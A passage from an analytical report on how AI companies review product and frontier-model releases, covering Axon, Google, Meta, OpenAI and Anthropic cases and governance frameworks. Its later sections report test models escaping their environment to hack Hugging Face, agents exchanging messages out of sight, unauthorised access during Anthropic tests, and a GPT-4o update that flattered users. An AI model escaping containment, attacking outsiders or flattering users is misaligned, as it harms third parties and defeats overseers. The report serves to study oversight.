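In 2022 the same board failed to stop a project that the chief executive wanted. Axon had proposed a small trial of a drone armed with a Taser, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board studied the idea for more than a year and voted 8–4 against the trial in May. The Policing Project, a New York University centre that supported the board's work, later explained that most members recognised the drone could save lives but thought it irresponsible to introduce it while some police forces failed to enforce their own rules. The board also drew up safeguards in case Axon went ahead, including a requirement that a human always make the decision to fire.

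Later that month, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to cameras meant to detect attacks. The board had never considered that use. Axon had promised to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them, and members had pleaded with the company to hold back.

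Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. Axon paused its Taser drone project the same day (Balsamo, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, 2022). In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members wrote that Axon had rejected their advice before, and that they had known when they joined that they could only advise. They also credited the board with successes, such as persuading Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

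The resignations seem to have brought about the pause, which the vote had not, although they came amid wider public criticism. But the pause was short, and the members who had resigned could not apply that pressure again. In January 2023 Smith announced partnerships with drone companies at Axon's conference, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. That July, Axon bought a Belgian drone maker.

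The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that Axon had not shipped any armed drones by September 2023. The company had replaced its ethics board with a council led by one of its own executives, and the old board's reports were no longer on its website.

Axon could reasonably disagree with the board about the trial, because the board was divided and four members had supported it. The more serious failure was that Smith publicly committed Axon to a much broader plan that the board had not reviewed.

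### Google's Bard

Google released Bard, a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT, in March 2023. The New York Times reported the following month that two of Google's reviewers had recommended against the release because they thought it could make inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, Jen Gennai, who led their team, removed the recommendation from their risk evaluation and played down the risks.

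Gennai disputed this account. She said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders then decided on a limited launch.

Even by Gennai's account, the reviewers had no authority to make the decision. They could list harms but could not advise the decision-makers to stop. If her critics are right, senior leaders may also have seen a milder assessment than the one the reviewers wrote. A company can guard against this by attaching the reviewers' original text to any summary their manager sends to senior leaders.

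The reviewers may have narrowed Bard's release. Google said that it released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates, but companies often release new products in stages for commercial and technical reasons.

Gennai had also explained Google's decisions on emotion recognition to Reuters in 2021. The same head of responsible innovation had therefore been involved both in blocking 13 labels for a photo tool and in a review that did not stop Bard. The two products carried different risks, but Google also had far more to lose by delaying Bard, because ChatGPT was attracting huge numbers of users and investors feared that chatbots would threaten Google's search business.

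### Meta's chatbot rules

Reviewers can also approve harmful rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

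Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. The examples about children had passed the company's own approval process, but Meta said they were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The public evidence doesn't show why reviewers approved the passages. Someone asked to approve 200 pages may read only the parts relevant to their job, and each department may assume that another has checked the examples. Staff may also have lost sight of the ethical questions, which is called ethical fading, if they had come to see the document as a technical guide for labelling chatbot answers. The ethicist's approval did not keep the passages out. It would have been more useful for one named person to check every rule about children and explain in writing why each was acceptable.

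### Automated risk reviews at Meta

Meta had meanwhile begun to replace many of its human reviewers. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the company's product risk assessments. Human reviewers had previously checked changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for harms such as privacy breaches. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

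Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complex issues. But NPR reported that the documents showed Meta was considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automation took over some of the work. The cuts suggest that the plan went ahead, but they do not show whether the automated decisions were good.

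The case for automation is reasonable, since a reviewer who must approve every button change has less time to review a new chatbot. A computer can also apply the same rule to every team, which would reduce the kind of inconsistency that researchers have found among research ethics committees. And a product manager may answer a short list of factual questions more carefully than a long form she knows nobody will read.

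Automated ethics review is riskiest at intake, when projects are first screened. An automated system may approve software that "sorts CVs" in seconds, whereas a curious human reviewer might ask what happens to the applicants at the bottom. The system also can't consult colleagues or resist pressure, so its independence depends on who can change its rules.

Microsoft has also automated part of its process. Employees answer a small set of factual questions about their product, and software selects the requirements that fit its level of risk. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on this step. Microsoft's software mainly selects requirements, whereas under Meta's plan, as NPR described it, software would often make the decision too.

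Meta could measure the quality of its system by having human reviewers reassess a random sample of automatic approvals without knowing what the software had decided. If 1% of these approvals were wrong, even a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake. Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions, but outsiders can learn little from an audit unless the company publishes how it chose the sample and how many errors it found.

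### Stakes, timing and the power to decide

| Case | Stage when reviewed | What the company stood to lose | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google credit scoring | Client's proposal | A deal and an early place in a large market | Internal committee | Stopped |
| Google emotion labels | Planned features | Additions to an existing tool | Internal committees | 13 labels stopped |
| Microsoft voice software | Developed but not fully released | Sales of a new product | Internal panel, after consulting the president | Released with limits |
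| IBM fever detection | Client's request | One project | Internal board | Stopped |
| Axon face recognition | No product in development | A possible future feature | Chief executive, on outside advice | Delayed six years |
| Axon Taser drone | Concept and proposed trial | A project the chief executive championed | Chief executive, against outside advice | Announced, then paused |
| Google Bard | Shortly before launch | Ground to a major competitor | Senior leaders | Released as an experiment |
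| Meta chatbot rules | Rules for chatbots in use | Freedom in designing a major product | Several departments | Approved, later corrected |

The reviews that stopped something mostly dealt with early proposals, and their reviewers had the power to refuse them. Bard was almost ready, commercially urgent, and controlled by senior leaders. Any of these differences might explain why its reviewers had less influence, but eight cases are too few to separate their effects. The table includes no case in which an independent panel with a binding veto reviewed an urgent launch of a major product.

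Microsoft's voice software shows that a panel can impose conditions on an existing product, so reviews can be useful after the proposal stage. Google's refusal to enter credit scoring shows that an objection can prevail despite a large potential market, although Google had no established credit business to protect. The Taser drone is the clearest evidence that early review isn't enough, because the board had more than a year to consider an early concept and Smith could still ignore the board.

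The power to decide also helps only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. The panels at Google and IBM consisted largely of the companies' own managers and executives, which gave their refusals force, but these people also share the company's interest in a successful launch. Axon's outside experts were more independent but could only advise. None of the eight cases combined that independence with the power to stop a release.

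### Why the public cases are unrepresentative

The roughly even split between successes and failures in these cases is not a reliable estimate of how often reviews work. Companies choose which successes to describe, and journalists tend to hear about failures from angry staff or leaked documents. Neither companies nor journalists are interested in ordinary reviews, in which a team adds a warning and everybody moves on.

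Two companies could each carry out 450 reviews a year, with the reviews changing 200 products at one and ten at the other. If each company published three flattering case studies and suffered one embarrassing leak, outsiders would see the same record.

Selective reporting can also create false patterns. Even if executives overruled reviewers equally often on famous and obscure products, newspapers would report a dispute over Bard but not one over an accounting tool, so reviews would seem to fail mainly when the stakes are high. That pattern is plausible for other reasons, including what ethics staff have told interviewers about launch dates, but the public cases are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

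Confidentiality rules can hide an ethics board's most valuable work, such as persuading a company to abandon a dangerous product. Axon's board wrote in 2019 that its deliberations appeared to have changed which products the company developed. Its members could discuss a technology once Axon had made it public, but they had to keep the details secret if Axon never brought it to production.

A company could correct much of this without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many of its reviews ended in each outcome, from no change to a stopped release. An outside auditor could then read a random 50 of Microsoft's 450 sensitive cases, including the original plans. If a fifth of those 50 had changed after the review began, the share for all 450 would probably be between about 9% and 31%. The auditor would still have to judge how many of the changes the teams would have made anyway.

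## Reviews of frontier model releases, 2023 to 2026

Companies publish little about how most of their product reviews work, but developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, publish more. Each leading developer publishes a safety framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs based on what it can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements these frameworks share. Outsiders can therefore check whether a company kept its promises, although it is still hard to know what the company would have done without them.

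### OpenAI's path to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For each area, OpenAI set two capability thresholds in advance, "High" and "Critical." In biology, a model reaches High if it could help someone with basic training create a known biological threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

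Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that gives unusually good laboratory advice. Staff first run automated tests on a version that rarely refuses requests, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has a preset score that, if reached, suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. Its members use their judgement as well as the scores, so a high score alone doesn't determine their conclusion.

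If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI does not list outright refusal as an option, though the third option has much the same effect if executives insist on the conditions. The group tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

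OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. He and his delegates also appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can decide without consulting them. The members know the most about the risks but have no right to decide, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster".

OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. In September 2024, The Decoder reported that the board's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, had the power to delay a release. Fortune (2025) describes the committee as a four-person panel that can halt releases. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it confirmed the committee's powers in agreements with two state attorneys general.

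The committee acts last and depends on executives for information, so it can't reverse a decision it never hears about. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, later testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

### Who can say no at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

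Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the decision to release a model to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees the policy. Since both have to approve, the officer has something close to a veto. But the officers so far have been co-founders with a large financial interest in the company's success. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. The trust and the board hear about release decisions, but releases don't need their approval.

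Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff write a safety case when a model reaches a critical level of ability. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before the model is released. Google has named several councils that could make that decision, all made up of its own people.

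| Company | Who recommends | Who approves | Who can overrule an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board and its safety committee |
| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, through its general authority over managers |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | Internal councils | Google's senior managers, through their general authority |

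OpenAI's committee comes closest to an independent body that can stop a release, but its independence is limited because all its members except Kolter also sit on the board of the operating company.

### Reviews that partners and executives could go around

Before OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, a Deployment Safety Board reviewed its models. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it. NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described the episode in court in May 2026, and that it was among the concerns that led OpenAI's directors to fire Altman. She thought the model posed little risk, but *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her as saying that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

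The review had no effect on this release because Microsoft already had the model. Microsoft also had a strong commercial reason to hurry, since it was about to relaunch Bing to compete with Google. OpenAI could have prevented the problem by withholding the model from Microsoft until the reviewers had finished.

In another case, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had exempted a new GPT model from safety board review. TokenFeed reports that she contacted the general counsel and made sure the board reviewed the model anyway. People who can grant exemptions from a review may have more influence over it than the reviewers do. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which conflicts with Murati's account if she meant the same model. Both accounts come from a lawsuit brought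 by Musk, who owns a rival company, although Murati testified under oath.

The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, and that the company sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. The company unveiled GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, so competition is a plausible reason for the rush.

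OpenAI later rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, a level at which its framework allowed release. A longer review might well have reached the same result. But if the tests had found something serious, staff would have had to argue for cancelling an event the company had already announced.

### Delays requested by OpenAI's board committee

Kolter's testimony in the same trial is the clearest public evidence that OpenAI's committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as recalling "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

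These delays count as the fourth of the five outcomes listed at the start, one step short of stopping a release. Kolter said he asked many more informal questions than the two formal requests he made, so the questions may have mattered more. An outsider who counted only formal decisions would miss these questions.

The public doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether OpenAI changed anything before release. Executives may have accepted the delays without resistance because they respected the committee, or because it asked for delays only when the company could easily wait. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing, for each request, the planned launch date, the actual one, and what staff did in between.

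OpenAI has announced some delays itself. In July 2025 it postponed an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, for the second time that summer. Altman said the company needed more time for safety checks, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. Extra testing is especially valuable for such a model because the company can't recall downloaded copies. This may have been one of Kolter's two delays, but he doesn't identify it in his quoted testimony.

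### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively agreeable. Users posted examples of it praising terrible business ideas and encouraging someone who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an account of what went wrong.

The update had passed the usual checks. It scored well on standard tests, and the people who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its term for this kind of flattery. The company gave more weight to favourable figures from many users than to a vague objection from a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

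A/B tests were a poor way to detect the problem, because people tend to like flattery. The fault that the testers had noticed helped raise the approval figures. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to trust those figures, since people use a product more if they like it.

OpenAI withdrew the update because of public ridicule, not because of the review. It then changed its procedure, promising to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if test scores were good. This gives a tester's unease more weight, but managers still decide whether it is serious enough to block a release.

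The Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem, because flattery falls far short of its definition of severe harm. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers. Fortune (2025) quotes a RAND Europe researcher who thought OpenAI might now handle persuasion through its ordinary usage rules or as a wider social and regulatory issue.

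OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that a limited number of staff were using. The model did unwanted things that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before letting some staff use it again. Because only staff had access, the company could find these faults without exposing the public to them.

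### Extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is better evidence that a written threshold can change a product. The company's policy required stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model could give such help.

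Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers, to block help with such weapons. It also tightened security to make the model harder to steal, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. The classifiers use computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions from scientists.

Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Claude Opus 4 but without the Level 3 safeguards, because its tests had shown that the smaller model didn't need them. Both models faced the same public scrutiny and commercial pressure, and Anthropic could have announced the safeguards for both if it had mainly wanted to look responsible. The different treatment suggests that the threshold affected the decision, although a company without a written policy might also have protected its more capable model first.

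Anthropic could still change its rules despite the threshold. About a week before the release, it narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to systems that handle the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the timing. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, since such insiders are very hard to stop. But because it revised the standard just before having to meet it, outsiders have reason to wonder whether it did so to fit the launch.

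### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, even if its competitors didn't, whenever a model's abilities outran its safeguards. Its reason, quoted from the new policy in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, was that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

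Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports.

Anthropic's argument assumes that a pause would last long enough for the company to lose its position, that its competitors would keep going, and that they would be less careful than Anthropic. The last assumption is convenient for Anthropic, and a competitor could say the same about itself. The argument is strongest for a pause of a year or more and weaker for one of a few weeks, when a leading company could probably keep its position.

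Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. Making the promise to pause conditional on being ahead is also a problem, because it releases Anthropic when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to break such a promise. Anthropic could reply that an honest, limited promise is better than a strict one it expects to break.

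OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) says the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

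These conditions are stricter than matching the competition, but companies could still weaken their safeguards one after another. Suppose one company releases a model with very weak protection against misuse. A second lowers its safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third follows the second. Each might correctly say that its decision added little risk, given what people could already get elsewhere, but together they would have abandoned most of their safeguards. OpenAI's public announcement would at least let others see when this started.

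Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, saying that whether it adopted the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in April 2025 that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad that it had updated its framework. By early 2026, all three companies had said publicly that their rivals' conduct could affect how strict they would be.

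### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix weaknesses in their software. The company cited a leap in the model's hacking ability. A general release could have given criminals the same tool before anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

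The written policy did not require this decision. Anthropic stated in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a model, that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The earlier version of the policy had set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but for hacking it promised only further assessment, so it had no hacking threshold equivalent to the one that led to extra safeguards for Opus 4.

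Anthropic's tests still informed the decision, since without them the company might not have known how well the model could hack. But the decision was discretionary, and Anthropic also had commercial reasons to limit access. The partners included large technology companies that might become long-term customers, the announcement publicized an exceptionally powerful model, and a hacking scandal would have been expensive.

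In June, Anthropic released a safer version for general use. A product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it. The restriction gave defenders about two months' head start and Anthropic time to add safeguards. The company could do the same with another model, but the episode did not create a rule that outsiders could hold it to.

### An attack that began in a safety test

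In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were being tested for hacking ability. Reviewers use such tests to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff had turned off or left out many of the safeguards that protect a released product so they could measure what the models could do.

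Not For Private Gain's account of the incident, based partly on OpenAI's technical report, includes several occasions when staff might have intervened:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | AI agents that should have been isolated begin exchanging messages |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to the test but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI then repairs |
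| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

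The release procedure could not have stopped this, because nobody was proposing a release. The Preparedness Framework also covered some internal use. If a model was rated High in cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards against the model's own harmful actions before "large-scale internal deployment", but a test may not count as deployment. OpenAI focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on work it considered riskier, and did not monitor these tests.

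OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would probably have prevented the attack. If so, the company protected its customers from the model better than it protected outsiders from its own experiments. Weaker protection during tests would have made sense when models could do little harm in them, but these models could attack real companies.

A gap in the rules only partly explains why the test continued in June, because staff knew about suspicious activity and could have stopped the test. They may have lacked the evidence to see how serious the activity was, or they may have been reluctant to interrupt important work. At the time, staff needed a good reason to stop. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity when its monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alarm, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

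Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access during tests, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. OpenAI says its board committee is overseeing the investigation, but it is unclear whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

### OpenAI slows Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had not previously placed any model at that level. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

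The threshold may not have changed this decision on its own, because the Hugging Face attack had become public about three weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the threshold and the attack as reasons for slowing down. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's own descriptions suggest that the attack had more influence than this statement implies.

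The attack is the best explanation for some of the measures, because they started immediately after it, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. The company stopped research jobs in which models could run code or reach the internet, then restarted them under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

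OpenAI's different rules for different models help isolate the effect of the threshold. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring of all tests and reinforcement learning that involved tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was at the High level. Once it thought Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. The threshold probably led to both this extra requirement and the pause of Astra work that did not meet the strictest security rules. However, the attack may have made staff more willing to call a borderline result Critical.

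OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. At first, only a small group of testers would be able to use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

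OpenAI did less than its framework appeared to require. The written rule for a Critical model was to "halt further development" until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused some work, continued other work under stricter controls, and wrote the safeguards as it went. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it had not done so. Not For Private Gain objects that a company should not improvise its standards at the moment it needs them. Its report also notes that a separate framework OpenAI wrote for regulators omits the halt rule.

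OpenAI could reply that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, so the halt rule did not yet apply. By the time it was sure, it had the safeguards ready. This reading is defensible, but it would let any company avoid a halt by postponing its final judgement. Safeguards are easier to design once staff know what a model can do, but OpenAI was then deciding what would be good enough for a product it badly wanted to sell.

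OpenAI reported large safety improvements. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when its normal safeguards were off, and Astra never did. The delay explains at most part of these improvements, because OpenAI says they came partly from long-running research.

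OpenAI also told the US administration about its plan to delay Astra, and a White House official described this as voluntary. The administration had been more active with the previous model, GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* reports that the administration asked OpenAI to give that model first to a short list of partners, with officials approving each customer. If OpenAI's executives knew that the government might ask them to delay Astra, they had less to lose by volunteering to do so.

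OpenAI had commercial reasons both to slow down and to keep going. A delay cost it money and gave its competitors time, but a second attack on another company could have cost far more. OpenAI slowed down but did not stop, and by mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Reviews before a model leaves the laboratory

After the summer of 2026, OpenAI began to move its reviews earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that standard an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

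*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A review just before release may be too late, even if the reviewers have a veto.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a review before moving to the next stage. During research, the company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This order works even if nobody foresaw the problem, so it usefully complements written thresholds.

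OpenAI had meanwhile paused again, halting training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The August controls had not been enough to prevent this. But OpenAI responded more strongly than it had in June, when staff saw suspicious activity and let the tests continue, even though the September breach was smaller. The new procedures and the memory of a very public failure probably both contributed to the change.

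The September pause, like the one in July, followed a breach. A stronger test of the new reviews would be a training run that OpenAI postponed because of a weak safety case, before any breach. The company could publish the number of such runs without describing the models. It would also need to say who can reject a safety case, because if the training team writes it and the team's own managers approve it, nobody new has the power to stop a run.

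## Which features of a review change outcomes

Most reviews combine several features, so when a review changes a release, it is hard to tell which feature was responsible. None of the studies above randomly varied a single feature of release reviews inside AI companies. We can therefore be at most moderately confident that a given feature changes AI releases, and only when good evidence from another field agrees with what AI companies have done. Our confidence is low when the case rests on a plausible mechanism and a few examples.

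### The right to stop a release

If a launch needs a reviewer's approval, the product manager has to persuade the reviewer, and not the other way round.

We have moderate confidence that some releases change when reviewers have the right to stop them. OpenAI's executives accepted two formal requests for delay from the board's safety committee, and panels at Google and IBM turned down clients' projects. Axon's ethics board had no right to stop a project, and the chief executive announced a Taser drone after the board voted against it. However, the ethics consultants in the intensive care trial shortened some patients' treatment without having a veto.

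A review's effect depends largely on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's board may reverse a decision, so a release goes ahead unless the directors act. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general give the safety committee a stronger power, the right to approve actions related to safety and security. A release would then have to wait until the committee agreed. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions count, so outsiders can't tell which releases need the committee's approval.

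### Reviewing a decision before people commit to it

Besides the cost of late changes, there is a psychological reason to start a review early. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on people who expected to justify their judgements to somebody else. In one experiment, participants wrote down their thoughts on controversial policies. Those who expected to explain themselves to someone whose opinions they didn't know considered more sides of the question, while those who knew the person's opinions moved towards those opinions. Participants who stated a position before learning they would have to explain it mostly thought of arguments in its favour.

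Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people reached the decision, not only in how it turned out. Otherwise people tend to defend themselves or say what the audience wants to hear. Accountability can even make some errors worse, such as when people who have to justify a prediction give more weight to irrelevant details.

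If the manager of the hiring software knows from the start that a reviewer will ask how he chose his fairness test, he has a reason to compare several tests. If he finds out only after his engineers have built the software, he has a reason to look for a test that it passes. Teams that go through the same review several times also learn which answers the reviewer likes, so changing reviewers between products might lead to more honest thinking.

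Many of these experiments involved students who made quick judgements with little at stake, but the evidence from real reviews is mostly consistent with their results. Danish developers had changed about half of their projects before they formally applied for approval, while ethics flags on finished conference papers mostly led to no change or to new wording. Axon's Taser drone is a counterexample, since the company announced it despite an early review. Frontier developers can't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so they need a second review later. We are moderately confident that a first review at the design stage changes more than a single review before launch.

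### Thresholds with a stated consequence

A threshold lets a company decide how much risk is too much before it knows whether that decision will delay a launch. The threshold also needs a set consequence, or crossing it leads only to discussion. Anthropic added extra safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which might have crossed its threshold, but not to Claude Sonnet 4, which had not. But OpenAI did not halt development when it placed Astra at the Critical level, although its framework seemed to require it to. We have moderate confidence that thresholds lead companies to add safeguards and low confidence that they lead companies to stop.

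Vague wording makes thresholds easier to avoid. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" one of them had met these criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed.

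The first description requires "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could argue that one hacked company doesn't meet it. Whether the second is met depends on how new the attack was and how well defended the target was, and OpenAI judges both itself. A company would leave less room for argument if it named the test, the score and the person who decides, and treated an unclear result as crossing the threshold.

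### Who chooses, pays and checks the reviewer

The strongest evidence on reviewer independence comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Certain plants had to have a private firm audit their pollution regularly and send the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect the plant to hire a more lenient one next time.

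The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and studied 473 plants. For 233 of them, chosen at random, they changed the arrangement in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

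The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors, who reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest firms.

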